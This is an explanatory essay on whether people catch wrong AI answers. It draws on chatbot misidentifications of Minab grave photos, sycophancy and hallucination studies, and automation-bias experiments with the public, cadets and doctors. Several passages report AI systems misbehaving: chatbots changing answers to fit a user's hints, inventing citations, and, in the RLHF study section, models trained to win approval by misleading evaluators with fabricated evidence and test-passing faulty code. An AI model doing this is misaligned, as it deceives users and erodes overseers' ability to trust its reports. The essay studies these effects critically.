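Sky TG24's *Strage di bambine in Iran, l'AI non riconosce la foto delle tombe* (2026) reports that when the Guardian challenged Gemini's answer, Gemini apologised, claimed to have re-examined the image and placed it in Gaza in November 2023. After a hint that the photograph came from Iran, it suggested Tehran during the pandemic, and then an earthquake in southern Iran. The later answers fit the hint, but all three were wrong. A user who already suspected an Iranian earthquake could easily have mistaken the last answer for confirmation.

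Asking both chatbots could also have misled someone who only wanted to know whether the photograph showed Minab. They would have received two confident denials and might have counted them as two checks. But one chatbot placed the graves in Turkey and the other in Indonesia, so at least one was wrong, and the disagreement was a good reason to trust neither. The photograph was only days old, so it could not have been in the models' training data. A correct response required either a successful news search or a statement that the location was unknown.

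Grok's answer spread well beyond the people who had asked for it. In *Czyje to groby, a czyje ciała* (2026), the Polish fact-checkers at Konkret24 traced the Jakarta story from X into Polish social media. Misleading notes appeared on X to "correct" posts of the photograph, including one of Browne's. One Facebook user credited the supposed pandemic picture to a photographer named Seyed Abbas. Seyed Abbas Araghchi is Iran's foreign minister, and he had posted the picture, which shows the Minab graves, on 2 March.

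The people who asked had good reason to be suspicious. The fact-checking organisation Full Fact identified another widely shared image, of mourners leaning over body bags in Iran, as fake. The Tehran Times had published a supposed satellite photograph of a destroyed American radar in Qatar, but it was an AI fake based on old Google Earth imagery, with all the parked cars in the same places as two years earlier. Jakarta had dug similar rows of graves during the pandemic, so even a careful person could have confused the two photographs. The users tried to check, as people often advise, but they chose a tool that could not reliably verify images.

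Alimardani and Rigot (2026), in *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War*, argue that generative AI lets every side in a war "trade documented reality for permanent doubt". The Minab photograph partly supports this, because doubt spread to people who had no wish to deny anything. But the doubt did not last for anyone who looked at the satellite images and video. The published accounts don't mention any official acting on the chatbots' mistake.

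### How often models invent things

Hallucination rates depend heavily on the task and the model. *GhostCite*, the study of invalid references in research papers, tested 13 models on producing academic citations. The share of citations they invented ranged from about 14 per cent for the best model to 95 per cent for the worst.

Batista and Griffiths cite two experiments from 2025 on how readily models agree with their users. In the first, models from seven families agreed with users' wrong opinions 64 per cent of the time on average (range 47 to 95 per cent). In the second, on medical and mathematical questions, models switched from a right answer to a wrong one in about 15 per cent of cases after the user disagreed. Asking a model "are you sure?" can therefore fail to fix a wrong answer, and can also lead the model to abandon a correct one.

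All these results predate the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better. None of the tests involved reading a ship's manifest alongside intercepted signals, so they don't measure the likelihood of the mistake in CNN's story.

Even a very low rate of false reports would leave a lot of checking to do, because real weapons shipments are rare. If one manifest in 10,000 lists weapons components, and a model reports it but also wrongly reports one in 1,000 of the others, about ten of its eleven reports will be false.

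## Experiments on whether ordinary people catch wrong AI answers

If ten of a model's eleven reports of weapons shipments are false, a checker has to reject ten and accept one. A checker who rejects all eleven catches every error but misses the real shipment. Experiments on how well people reject wrong outputs therefore also have to count how many correct ones they accept.

An explanation can lead people to accept more wrong outputs in two ways. It may make them more willing to accept any output, without changing how well they can tell right outputs from wrong ones, or it may make the two harder to tell apart. Checkers can correct the first problem by setting a stricter standard. A stricter standard helps less with the second, because they will reject more real alerts than before for every false alarm they catch.

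### Two measures

Psychologists separate these effects with a statistic called d′ (pronounced "d prime"):

d′ = z(acceptance of correct outputs) − z(acceptance of wrong outputs)

The function z turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Fifty per cent becomes 0, 84 per cent about 1, and 16 per cent about −1. The idea behind the formula is that a person finds correct outputs more believable on average than wrong ones, and accepts any output above some threshold of believability. The statistic d′ is the difference in believability between the average correct output and the average wrong one. Someone who accepts correct and wrong outputs equally often has a d′ of 0, whether they accept 10 per cent of them or 90 per cent. Lowering the threshold raises both acceptance rates but leaves d′ unchanged.

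False trust is the share of accepted outputs that are wrong. Unlike d′, it depends on how often the machine is wrong.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that adding explanations raises the share of correct outputs a person accepts from 80 to 88 per cent, and the share of wrong outputs they accept from 40 to 60 per cent.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs accepted | 80% | 88% |
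| Wrong outputs accepted | 40% | 60% |
| d′ | 1.09 | 0.92 |
| False trust, if 70 outputs in 100 are correct | 18% | 23% |
| Right decisions, if 70 outputs in 100 are correct | 74% | 74% |
| Right decisions, if 1 output in 100 is correct | 60% | 40% |

If this person had lowered their threshold enough to accept 60 per cent of wrong outputs and nothing else had changed, they would accept 91 per cent of correct ones. They accept 88 per cent, so they have also become slightly worse at telling correct outputs from wrong ones.

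When the AI system is right 70 per cent of the time, this change in behaviour hardly affects the share of right decisions, because people gain about as much on the correct outputs as they lose on the wrong ones. When almost every output is a false alarm, the same change lowers that share from 60 per cent to 40. An experiment with a fairly accurate AI system can therefore find no effect on accuracy and miss the large drop that would occur among people checking mostly false alerts.

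### The Army Research Laboratory experiment

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested whether more persuasive explanations lead to worse decisions. They recruited 320 members of the public online. Half judged whether secondary-school students would pass a course, and the other half judged whether adults earned more than about $108,000 a year in today's money. For each of 20 cases, participants saw a table of facts about the person and a prediction from the language model GPT-4o, then made their own choice and learned whether it was right. The model was right for two-thirds of the students and three-quarters of the adults.

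One group saw only the prediction. Another also saw a neutral explanation, and a third saw an explanation written "using a persuasive style". For the fourth group, the researchers asked the model for "a propaganda and logical fallacies style", and it produced a speech that began "Ladies and gentlemen" and praised a 28-year-old manager for wielding her degree "like a sword of triumph". The explanations mostly repeated facts already in the table, so they gave participants little new evidence, much like a briefing that restates an alarm.

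The researchers preregistered three predictions, recording them before collecting the data, so they could not pick out whichever results looked interesting. They examined other questions only afterwards, and those exploratory results need to be replicated before anyone relies on them.

| Question | Result | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Did accuracy change? | No significant difference between the four groups | Preregistered |
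| Did people follow the AI more often? | Yes with neutral explanations (p = 0.03); the rise with persuasive ones narrowly missed significance, and extreme ones brought no further gain | Preregistered |
| Did confidence match accuracy less well? | No sign of it | Preregistered |
| Which predictions did people follow more? | Agreement with wrong predictions rose as much as agreement with correct ones, and sometimes more | Exploratory |
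| Did decisions take longer? | Yes with extreme explanations, and the times varied widely | Exploratory |
| How many people beat the AI's accuracy? | 30% with no explanation, 31% with neutral, 23% with persuasive and 24% with extreme; not a significant difference | Exploratory |

Marusich and colleagues expected accuracy to fall and reliance on the AI to rise as the explanations became more persuasive. Accuracy did not fall, and people followed the AI no more with the propaganda than with the neutral text. They suggest that participants may not have found the propaganda convincing, which seems likely, since a speech about shattering glass ceilings is out of place in an answer about what somebody earns. These results are not very reassuring about alerts, because a generated intelligence briefing would sound like the neutral explanations, the ones that clearly increased reliance.

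The exploratory finding on wrong predictions could explain why people followed a mostly correct model more often without becoming more accurate, as in the invented example above. But the expected gain in accuracy was small anyway. If a model is right 70 per cent of the time and agreement rises by five percentage points for both right and wrong predictions, accuracy rises by only two points, which an experiment could easily miss.

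The delay may matter more to a warning officer than to someone guessing incomes. The researchers started timing only after the whole explanation had appeared on the screen, so the extra time they measured doesn't include the time the text took to appear.

GPT-4o was already an old model when the paper came out. The researchers gave the same instructions to GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and automatic measures of persuasive language showed a similar pattern across the three styles. They did not test the newer models' texts on people.

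### Answers that people cannot check

The participants in that experiment could form a view by looking at the table. For *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) wanted people who could follow an explanation but not work out the answer. They gave 125 high-school graduates eight problems each in mathematics, physics and chemistry from the entrance examination for India's leading engineering colleges. A language model had answered the problems, getting half of them wrong. Participants earned 25 cents for each answer they judged correctly.

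The researchers divided the participants into five groups of 25. Besides the answer, some saw an argument for it, and some saw arguments for and against it. Others saw the model's reasoning trace, the working text it generates before answering, or a summary of that trace. The d′ values in this table were calculated from the paper's acceptance rates; the paper does not report them.

| Shown with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | False trust |
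|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | 47.3% |
| Argument for it | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | 40.9% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | 43.6% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | 41.9% |

In the study by Palod and colleagues, participants told right answers from wrong ones better with every kind of explanation than with none, and the full reasoning trace did at least as well as the two-sided explanation. These results do not support the paper's conclusion that one-sided arguments and reasoning traces are "persuasive but not informative" and that only two-sided explanations really helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. False trust was highest among people who saw no explanation. The researchers attribute this to participants' limited knowledge of the subjects, but all five groups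 had the same limitation.

The one-sided argument led people to accept slightly more wrong answers and many more correct ones. Compared with the one-sided argument, the two-sided explanation reduced acceptance of wrong answers by 11 points and of correct answers by 6, so part of its apparent benefit came from making people more cautious overall.

All of these comparisons are uncertain because each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so a gap of seven points between two groups could easily arise by chance. The main text reports no significance tests. The experiment gives reason to test two-sided explanations on more people and to doubt that one-sided explanations always make checking worse.

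Participants' feeling that an explanation made sense was a poor guide to whether the answer was right. They found the one-sided argument helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer in 83 per cent of cases, although a different model had written it afterwards. They found the actual reasoning trace helpful in only 56.5 per cent. When they found a trace helpful, they accepted 87 per cent of the answers and judged 56 per cent correctly, compared with 36 per cent accepted and 67 per cent judged correctly when they did not.

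### Evidence within reach

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people eight claims each from professional fact-checking sites, such as the claim that a windmill can never generate as much energy as went into building it. A language model had judged each claim true or false, and half its verdicts were wrong. Participants could open the documents behind the verdict and had up to five minutes to decide whether to use it or "do more research".

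One group saw the model's verdict and its certainty as a percentage. A second group also saw an explanation of the verdict, and a third saw an explanation of why the model was more or less certain. Both explanations pointed to passages in two documents, which everyone could open with a click.

| Explanation | Correct verdicts used | Wrong verdicts used | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% | 0.98 |
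| Of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 0.98 |
| Of the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 1.03 |

The differences between the groups were not statistically significant, and d′ (again calculated from the acceptance rates) was almost the same in all three. Explanations tied to the evidence did not make people rely more on wrong verdicts.

The obvious reason is that people looked at the documents. Nearly two-thirds opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. Warren and colleagues contrast this with an earlier experiment in which people had to follow a link to another website to see a source, and did so only 22 to 28 per cent of the time. Some participants also used the explanations to catch the AI's mistakes. One wrote, "Sometimes by reading the explanations I could spot errors in the AI's logic."

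But every group had the documents, so the experiment cannot show what would have happened without them. The explanations also made people check less. In the group without explanations, 83 per cent opened every document, compared with 55 and 57 per cent in the two groups with explanations. The reduced checking did no measurable harm in this experiment, but the explanations referred to real documents and the researchers had told everyone to treat the evidence as reasonably reliable. A briefing that cites an invented intercept would reassure people in the same way.

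The researchers showed participants documents without identifying the sources, and some participants tried to guess how reliable a document was from its style. Several took statistics as a sign of reliability. One said they would usually side with the AI if the evidence had numbers from "respectable sources".

### Models trained to win approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) also describes an evaluator whom invented statistics convinced. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common way to train language models. Developers typically build a second model that predicts which answers people will approve of, then adjust the language model so that its answers score well. The worry is that the language model can raise its score by making its mistakes harder to notice, as well as by being right more often.

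Wen and colleagues compared small language models before and after such training. In one task, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide which of two answers about a long passage was correct. They could see the passage and the model's argument for its choice. In the other task, ten students of computing or electronics had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run their own tests on it.

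Training hardly improved the models' answers, but people approved of them more often. For the reading task, the researchers trained one model to score well with a predictor built for that task and another to score well with a general one. Acceptance of wrong answers rose from 41 to 65 per cent with the first and from 47 to 70 per cent with the second. For programs, it rose from 30 to 48 per cent. After the task-specific training, evaluators misjudged 58.5 per cent of all answers, more than they would have by guessing at random.

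The evaluators put at least as much effort into checking the trained models' work. The readers used their full three minutes both before and after training, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests. But training had removed faults that made wrong answers easier to spot. Before training, a model might start by defending answer A and finish by defending B. Afterwards, its arguments were consistent, its invented evidence was relevant, and some of its broken programs passed every test the evaluator thought of. In one case, the model supported a wrong answer about academic publishing with made-up economic figures, which the evaluator cited as a reason to agree.

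How far ordinary training produces models that mislead people is in dispute. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll attribute much of the original result to major bugs they found in the code. They report that the reading task cut passages so short during training that 86 to 88 per cent of examples lacked the information needed to identify the right answer. A model can't learn to answer correctly from such examples, though it can learn to be persuasive. When they repeated one experiment with the bugs fixed and a newer model, training seemed to make the model much more accurate instead of more misleading. They do not question the general claim that optimising for human approval gives models an incentive to mislead.

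Their criticism greatly weakens the claim that standard training produced the effect. But the evaluators still accepted most of the wrong answers from a model that argued well, even though they had relevant skills, a text to check against and money at stake. The bug also resembles the situation with alerts, where a model writing a briefing from a single satellite alarm lacks the information to know whether there is a missile. If its developers trained it on officers' approval of its briefings, it too could improve its score mainly by becoming more convincing.

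### Asking a chatbot for the answer

In the experiments described so far, the AI's answer appeared whether or not people wanted it. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, let people choose whether to ask. The two Wharton School researchers gave participants seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer and a correct one that takes some thought. Some participants had a chatbot beside the question. The researchers had secretly instructed it to give the correct answer on some puzzles and the tempting wrong one on others, each time with a short rationale.

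The first experiment had 359 participants. Those with a chatbot consulted it on slightly more than half the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7 per cent of its correct answers and 79.8 per cent of its wrong ones, which gives a d′ of about 0.62. Participants without a chatbot solved 45.8 per cent of the puzzles. Those with one solved 71.0 per cent when it was set to be right and 31.5 per cent when it was set to be wrong. Overall, participants with a chatbot were about 12 points more confident in their answers than those without, although roughly half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

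Two further experiments brought the total to 1,372 people. The pattern persisted under time pressure, and also when people were paid for correct answers and told after each puzzle whether they were right. People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its mistakes, and those who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to.

Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. The 80 per cent figure probably overstates it, because many of those who "followed" a mistake would have made it unaided. The chatbot's wrong answers were the same ones that tempt people anyway, and participants without a chatbot got more than half the puzzles wrong. The 14-point drop in accuracy is a better measure of the harm, though that average includes people who never asked the chatbot.

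Participants' trust in the chatbot was also reasonable, because nobody had told them it would be wrong half the time and they had little reason to expect an ordinary chatbot to fail so often on short puzzles. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a better system can be sensible. According to Wharton Executive Education (2026), they also argue that AI now influences decisions as much as intuition and deliberation do. Results from seven puzzles cannot establish that, but they show that people can ask for help, receive a wrong answer and become more confident.

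### Rejecting an AI's accusations

In a lie-detection experiment, people made the opposite mistake and trusted a good AI system too little. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, asked 373 people each to read ten short statements about events such as car accidents, operations and missed work deadlines. Half of the statements were lies. Each statement appeared with an AI lie detector's verdict, shown as a point on a scale from certain lie to certain truth. The detector was fictitious, and the researchers set its verdicts to be right 89 per cent of the time for one group and 54 per cent for the other. Participants rated the statements on the same scale.

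On average, participants moved the detector's verdict 19 points out of 100 towards "truthful" when it labelled a statement a lie, but only 5 points the other way when it labelled a statement truthful. They adjusted lie verdicts more when the detector gave them with higher confidence.

Part of this could be an artefact of the scale. If the machine is very confident that a statement is a lie, someone who agrees but is less sure will seem to deviate a lot, and there is hardly any room to deviate in the other direction. But people's deviations grew with the machine's confidence only for accusations. For verdicts of "truthful" they stayed about the same size, so the scale is probably not the whole explanation.

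The deviations also made people's verdicts worse. Loconte and colleagues measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a random true statement gets a higher truth rating than a random lie. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1. The accurate detector scored 0.90, but the people it advised scored 0.76. People advised by the poor detector scored 0.57 and the detector itself scored 0.54, a difference that could be due to chance.

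The researchers give two explanations. People overestimate their ability to spot lies, and those who thought they were better than the machine departed further from its judgments. People also tend to assume that others are honest, partly because lying is fairly rare, and they know that a false accusation does harm. Participants were reluctant to call people liars even though they had no money at stake and the researchers had not told them that anything would happen to those they accused.

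In 1983, Petrov also distrusted a machine that reported high confidence. He was right and most of these participants were wrong, mainly because they were rejecting accusations from a detector that was usually right, or at worst about as good as guessing, whereas nearly every missile alert is false.

### What could reconcile the results

People may overrule an AI on tasks where they feel competent, whether or not they are. Almost everyone has an opinion about whether a story sounds honest, but few high-school graduates have one about an advanced physics problem. Loconte and colleagues cite an analysis of many earlier experiments, which found that combining people with AI tends to help on tasks where people are better than the AI and to hurt where the AI is better. It may also matter whether people asked for the advice. In another lie-detection study they cite, people who chose to see an algorithm's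 predictions were more likely to agree when it classified a statement as a lie than people who got the predictions automatically. Shaw and Nave's participants also chose to consult the chatbot, as did the analyst who reportedly asked one about a Chinese ship's cargo.

Being able to check the evidence also seems to matter. Discrimination was around 1.0 when people could open the evidence and between about 0.2 and 0.6 when they had only the model's answer and explanation. This comparison is rough, because exam problems differ from news claims in many other ways. Evidence also helps only if people have time to use it. Wen and colleagues' readers had the source text and still did badly, but they had three minutes for a long passage, while the fact-checkers had five minutes for two short documents.

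People also have to read the explanation before they can find anything wrong with it. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer inside an AI explanation, and 87 per cent of participants missed it. In 45 per cent of cases, participants spent less than five seconds on the AI's explanation. The hidden instruction was in an easy case where the AI agreed with what everyone had already chosen, so they had little reason to read it. They did pay attention to the task itself, since seeing the AI's suggestions raised their accuracy from 65.5 to 72.3 per cent. A checker who already suspects an attack is in the same position when a briefing agrees, and may skim the text that contains the mistake.

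The stakes were low in all of these experiments. Wen and colleagues paid their evaluators more for right decisions, but a wrong decision cost an evaluator at most $8. Shaw and Nave's participants still followed the chatbot when they were paid for right answers, but we can't tell from the effect of a small bonus how people would behave with lives at risk.

The consequences of accepting an output varied more. Accepting a wrong answer to a puzzle hurts nobody, whereas calling someone a liar feels like doing them harm. A missile alert is more like the accusation, because accepting it means believing that something rare and terrible is happening, and could lead to disaster. People may therefore resist alerts more than exam answers, and since nearly all alerts are false, they would usually be right to. But the lie detector's confident accusations came with no reasons, and Loconte and colleagues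 suggest that they may have lacked enough justification to overcome people's assumption of honesty. A generated briefing would supply reasons to believe the alert, whether or not they were true.

Which choice is easier also matters. Warren and colleagues' participants could choose to "do more research" without having to do any, so doubting the AI took no effort. A duty officer may find it easier to escalate an alert than to dismiss it, as in June 1980.

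## Experiments on soldiers, doctors and other trained checkers

Few of the people in those experiments had any training in the task. A missile warning officer has practised for years and knows what a real launch should look like, which ought to make a false alarm easier to reject. But people who work every day with a machine that is usually right can also stop checking it. Experiments on soldiers and doctors help show which effect is stronger, although hardly any involved alerts.

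### The West Point experiment

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, report what they call the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. In May 2025 they surveyed 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public who had done the same experiment in 2022 as part of a much larger survey in nine countries. To make the groups similar, they used only people from that survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

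Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's. They had to judge by the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. After five untimed practice rounds with feedback, they identified ten more aircraft with a limit of seven or ten seconds each. In the first five, part of the aircraft was hidden, but a careful person could still work out the answer. The last five were harder, and in some, one of the three features was completely hidden.

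In most rounds, participants then received a recommendation from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could keep or change their answer. The recommendation was right about half the time. The researchers described some advisers as having "undergone extensive testing and training" and others as still going through it.

| | Public | Cadets | Rounds counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed their answer | 23% | 14% | All rounds with advice |
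| Changed their answer (second set of figures) | 11.6% | 6.5% | Not stated |
| Switched to a wrong AI answer | 9.0% | 3.9% | All easier rounds with AI advice, right or wrong |
| Switched to a wrong AI answer (adjusted) | 18.2% | 8.3% | Easier rounds with wrong AI advice |
| "Algorithm aversion" | 45.1% | 44.4% | All easier rounds with AI advice, right or wrong |

The first set of switching rates is the share of all advised answers that people changed, for better or worse. Kahn and colleagues use the second set to compare kinds of adviser, but do not explain how they calculated it. Its figures are about half as large, so it may count only some of the changes, such as those in one direction. In both sets, cadets changed their answers less often than the public.

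The first measure of automation bias includes rounds in which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. The second excludes those rounds and adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, knowledge of AI and attitudes to it, so it is a better estimate of how often wrong advice misled people. On either measure, cadets followed wrong AI advice less than half as often as the public. However, the cadets made only 20 such mistakes, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for their adjusted rate is 4.4 to 12.1 per cent.

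The real gap between the cadets and the public may be wider, because wrong advice can mislead only someone who starts with the right answer, and the cadets probably did so more often. They correctly identified 77 per cent of the practice aircraft, compared with 52 per cent for the public. If both groups did as well in the easier timed rounds as they did in practice, wrong AI advice led the public to abandon about 35 per cent of their right answers and the cadets about 11 per cent.

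The figures for algorithm aversion are much less useful. The paper defines it as rejecting correct AI advice, and counts people as following advice only if they switched to it. The AI was right in about half the rounds, so an aversion rate of 45 per cent of all rounds means people "rejected" correct advice about nine times out of ten. Most of the cadets must have identified the aircraft correctly before they saw the advice, so they could not switch to the correct answer. The paper says it looked only at advice that contradicted the first answer, but its totals of 1,592 rounds for the public and 516 for the cadets are about what they would have been without that restriction.

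The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that cadets and the public are equally averse to algorithms, or that people reject good AI advice more often than they follow bad advice. Rejecting good advice can be as deadly as following bad advice. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected its output.

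### What might have protected the cadets

Kahn and colleagues think that military education and experience with AI probably helped. West Point teaches all its cadets about military technology and how to work with AI, and cadets expect to use such systems in combat. The researchers also seriously considered that soldiers might do worse than civilians, because the speed of modern war might push officers to let machines decide. The results are evidence against this, at least for these cadets and this task.

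The cadets' opinions of AI were also sensible. They were more likely than the public to find it exciting and expect benefits from it, but they also worried more about its dangers. On balance, they disagreed that AI is more accurate than humans, while the public agreed. The cadets changed their answers 8.5 per cent of the time when the adviser had been extensively tested and 4.6 per cent when it was still in testing. The public changed theirs 11.7 and 11.4 per cent of the time. Petrov similarly distrusted the Soviet satellite system in 1983, partly because it was new.

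The cadets' skill at recognising aircraft is a simpler explanation. The public's practice score of 52 per cent was barely better than guessing between two answers. A person who is guessing has little to lose by taking advice, and nobody had told participants that the advice would be wrong half the time. Some of the reported automation bias may therefore have been a reasonable response to not knowing the answer.

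But the data only weakly support this explanation. The difference between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, and those scores did not significantly predict who would follow wrong advice. In the nine-country survey, Horowitz and Kahn (2023, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*) found that each extra correct practice answer reduced the rate of switching by only about one percentage point. Cadets averaged 1.25 more correct practice answers than the public, so by that measure their skill would explain about one point of the nine-point difference in switching. Five practice rounds are a crude test of skill, though, so the true effect could be larger.

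Knowledge of AI is also a doubtful explanation for the cadets' results. Cadets scored about twice as high as the public on AI knowledge, but in the main regression neither background in AI nor attitudes to it predicted who followed wrong advice. If lessons about AI had protected the cadets, people with a stronger background in AI should have made fewer of these mistakes. Something else about the cadets may have mattered, such as self-confidence or a habit of sticking to decisions. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because attendance at West Point was not randomly assigned.

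Horowitz and Kahn had found that, in the full sample of 9,000 adults, people with a middling background in AI were the most likely to change their answer after AI advice. They used a statistical model to estimate that this group changed their answer 25 per cent of the time, compared with about 20 per cent for people with the least background and 16 per cent for those with the most. The researchers compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it.

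The top end of that curve is uncertain because only 25 people answered both of the survey's questions about AI correctly. The curve shows how often people changed their answers, and some changes were improvements, so a person who switches 25 per cent of the time isn't necessarily more biased than one who switches 16 per cent of the time.

Horowitz and Kahn also argued that a survey of the public was a fair guide to the military, because they saw no reason why military personnel would perform differently on this task. The later West Point results suggest that this was wrong, and are a good reason to be careful about applying the results of any experiment on the public to trained officers, including the many experiments on headlines and exam questions.

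The three years between the surveys weaken the comparison further. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and by 2025 a student could easily have learned from experience that AI makes things up. Kahn and colleagues reply that recognising aircraft does not depend on knowing about technology. That is true, but the experiment was about whether to trust the adviser. They also argue that the average person's understanding of AI had probably not changed much, which is doubtful for university students, who are not average users of AI. The cadets were also all American, while the public came from nine countries, and the main regression did not adjust for nationality.

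The most important limitation for persuasive evidence is that the adviser gave no reasons. Cadets learned only whether it judged the aircraft friendly or hostile and how much testing it had been through. A generated briefing might add that glare had distorted the outline of the tail, or that an enemy squadron had just taken off nearby. Danry and colleagues found that a wrong verdict on a headline could be more convincing with an explanation than without one. It is not known whether cadets would resist an explanation as well as they resisted a bare recommendation.

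### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Doctors have taken part in many more of these experiments than soldiers, and the results are less encouraging. In one, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms (X-rays of the breast) on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked. Each came with a rating supposedly from a new AI system. The first ten ratings were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives the results by experience:

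| Radiologists | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists misread more than half of the mammograms for which the AI's suggestion was wrong. The drop from the first column to the second overstates the harm, because the first column includes the benefit of correct suggestions. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026) reports a study of 223 health professionals that avoided this problem by comparing their decisions with a baseline. Incorrect AI advice reduced their accuracy to well below that baseline.

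The ten correct ratings at the start may have mattered too. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors with a consistently very accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied. Missile warning officers see so many false detections that they have little reason to become complacent about an attack. But they could come to trust a briefing assistant that is reliable about weather, satellite positions and equipment faults, and still trust it when it wrongly reports an attack.

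Bad advice may do similar damage whether it seems to come from a person or an AI. Gaube and colleagues gave doctors human-written advice and labelled some of it as coming from an AI. According to *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), inaccurate advice significantly reduced accuracy under either label. The West Point cadets also changed their answers about equally often for AI and human advisers (6.5 and 6.1 per cent). Labelling a briefing as AI-written might therefore do little to make trained checkers more careful.

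A 2025 randomised trial more closely resembled how people use chatbots at work. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the plan, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* gives the results. The participants were 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate a chatbot's answers critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional patients. They could consult ordinary medical resources and, if they wished, recommendations from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted serious errors in the recommendations for three of the six patients.

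Doctors given error-free recommendations scored an average of 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3 per cent for doctors whose recommendations contained planted errors. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right 90.5 per cent of the time with error-free recommendations and 76.1 per cent of the time with those containing errors.

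These averages cover all six patients, but only three of the recommendations contained errors. If the errors had no effect on the other three patients, the loss on the affected patients was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70 per cent of doctors in both groups consulted ChatGPT. The rest never looked at the recommendations, so the effect on those who did may have been even larger.

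The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether doctors with flawed advice did worse than they would have done alone. It also cannot show whether the course helped, because everyone had taken it. But it does show that doctors with 20 hours of training could still be misled by errors in a chatbot's advice, even when they had time to check it and were free to ignore it. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports that in a later trial with 72 doctors, warning cues next to the recommendations improved scores by 7.6 points.

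Doctors can also fail to benefit from good advice. *AI Consilium* (2026), which reviews several trials, describes one in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, even though GPT-4 did well on its own. In an experiment on pathologists, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that those who reported more experience relied less on AI. This protects them from its mistakes but may also lead them to ignore it when it is right. Time pressure seemed to pull people's final judgments closer to the AI's suggestion, which is a concern for anyone with only minutes to assess a missile alert.

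### Adding reasons to the diagnosis

The trials that come closest to testing persuasive evidence gave doctors an explanation as well as a diagnosis. Jabbour and colleagues tested clinicians with an AI model that they had deliberately biased. *AI Consilium* reports that the biased model reduced clinicians' diagnostic accuracy and that visual explanations did not eliminate the effect. A picture showing which parts of a scan the model relied on should help a doctor notice that it used the wrong parts, but only if the doctor studies the picture and knows which parts are relevant.

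*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared several kinds of explanation. The researchers asked 623 members of the public whether photographs showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or an ordinary mole. An AI system's verdict was right for 10 of the 12 photographs. Some people saw only the verdict and the system's confidence. Others also saw a heat map of the regions that had influenced the system, similar photographs, or an explanation by a language model.

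| Shown to the public | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| Verdict and heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Verdict and similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Verdict and written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The written explanations helped most when the verdict was right and did the most harm when it was wrong. They rarely included invented symptoms. More often, they described an ambiguous feature as if it clearly met the criteria for cancer, for instance by calling a slightly irregular mole asymmetrical. Such errors are harder to catch than invented facts because the photograph shows something that roughly fits the description.

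Another 153 participants were primary care doctors. Their task was harder because they had to name the skin disease in each photograph instead of choosing between two options. Their accuracy held steady when the AI was wrong, even with a convincing explanation, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. The article calls expertise a "firewall" because doctors can compare an explanation with what they already know.

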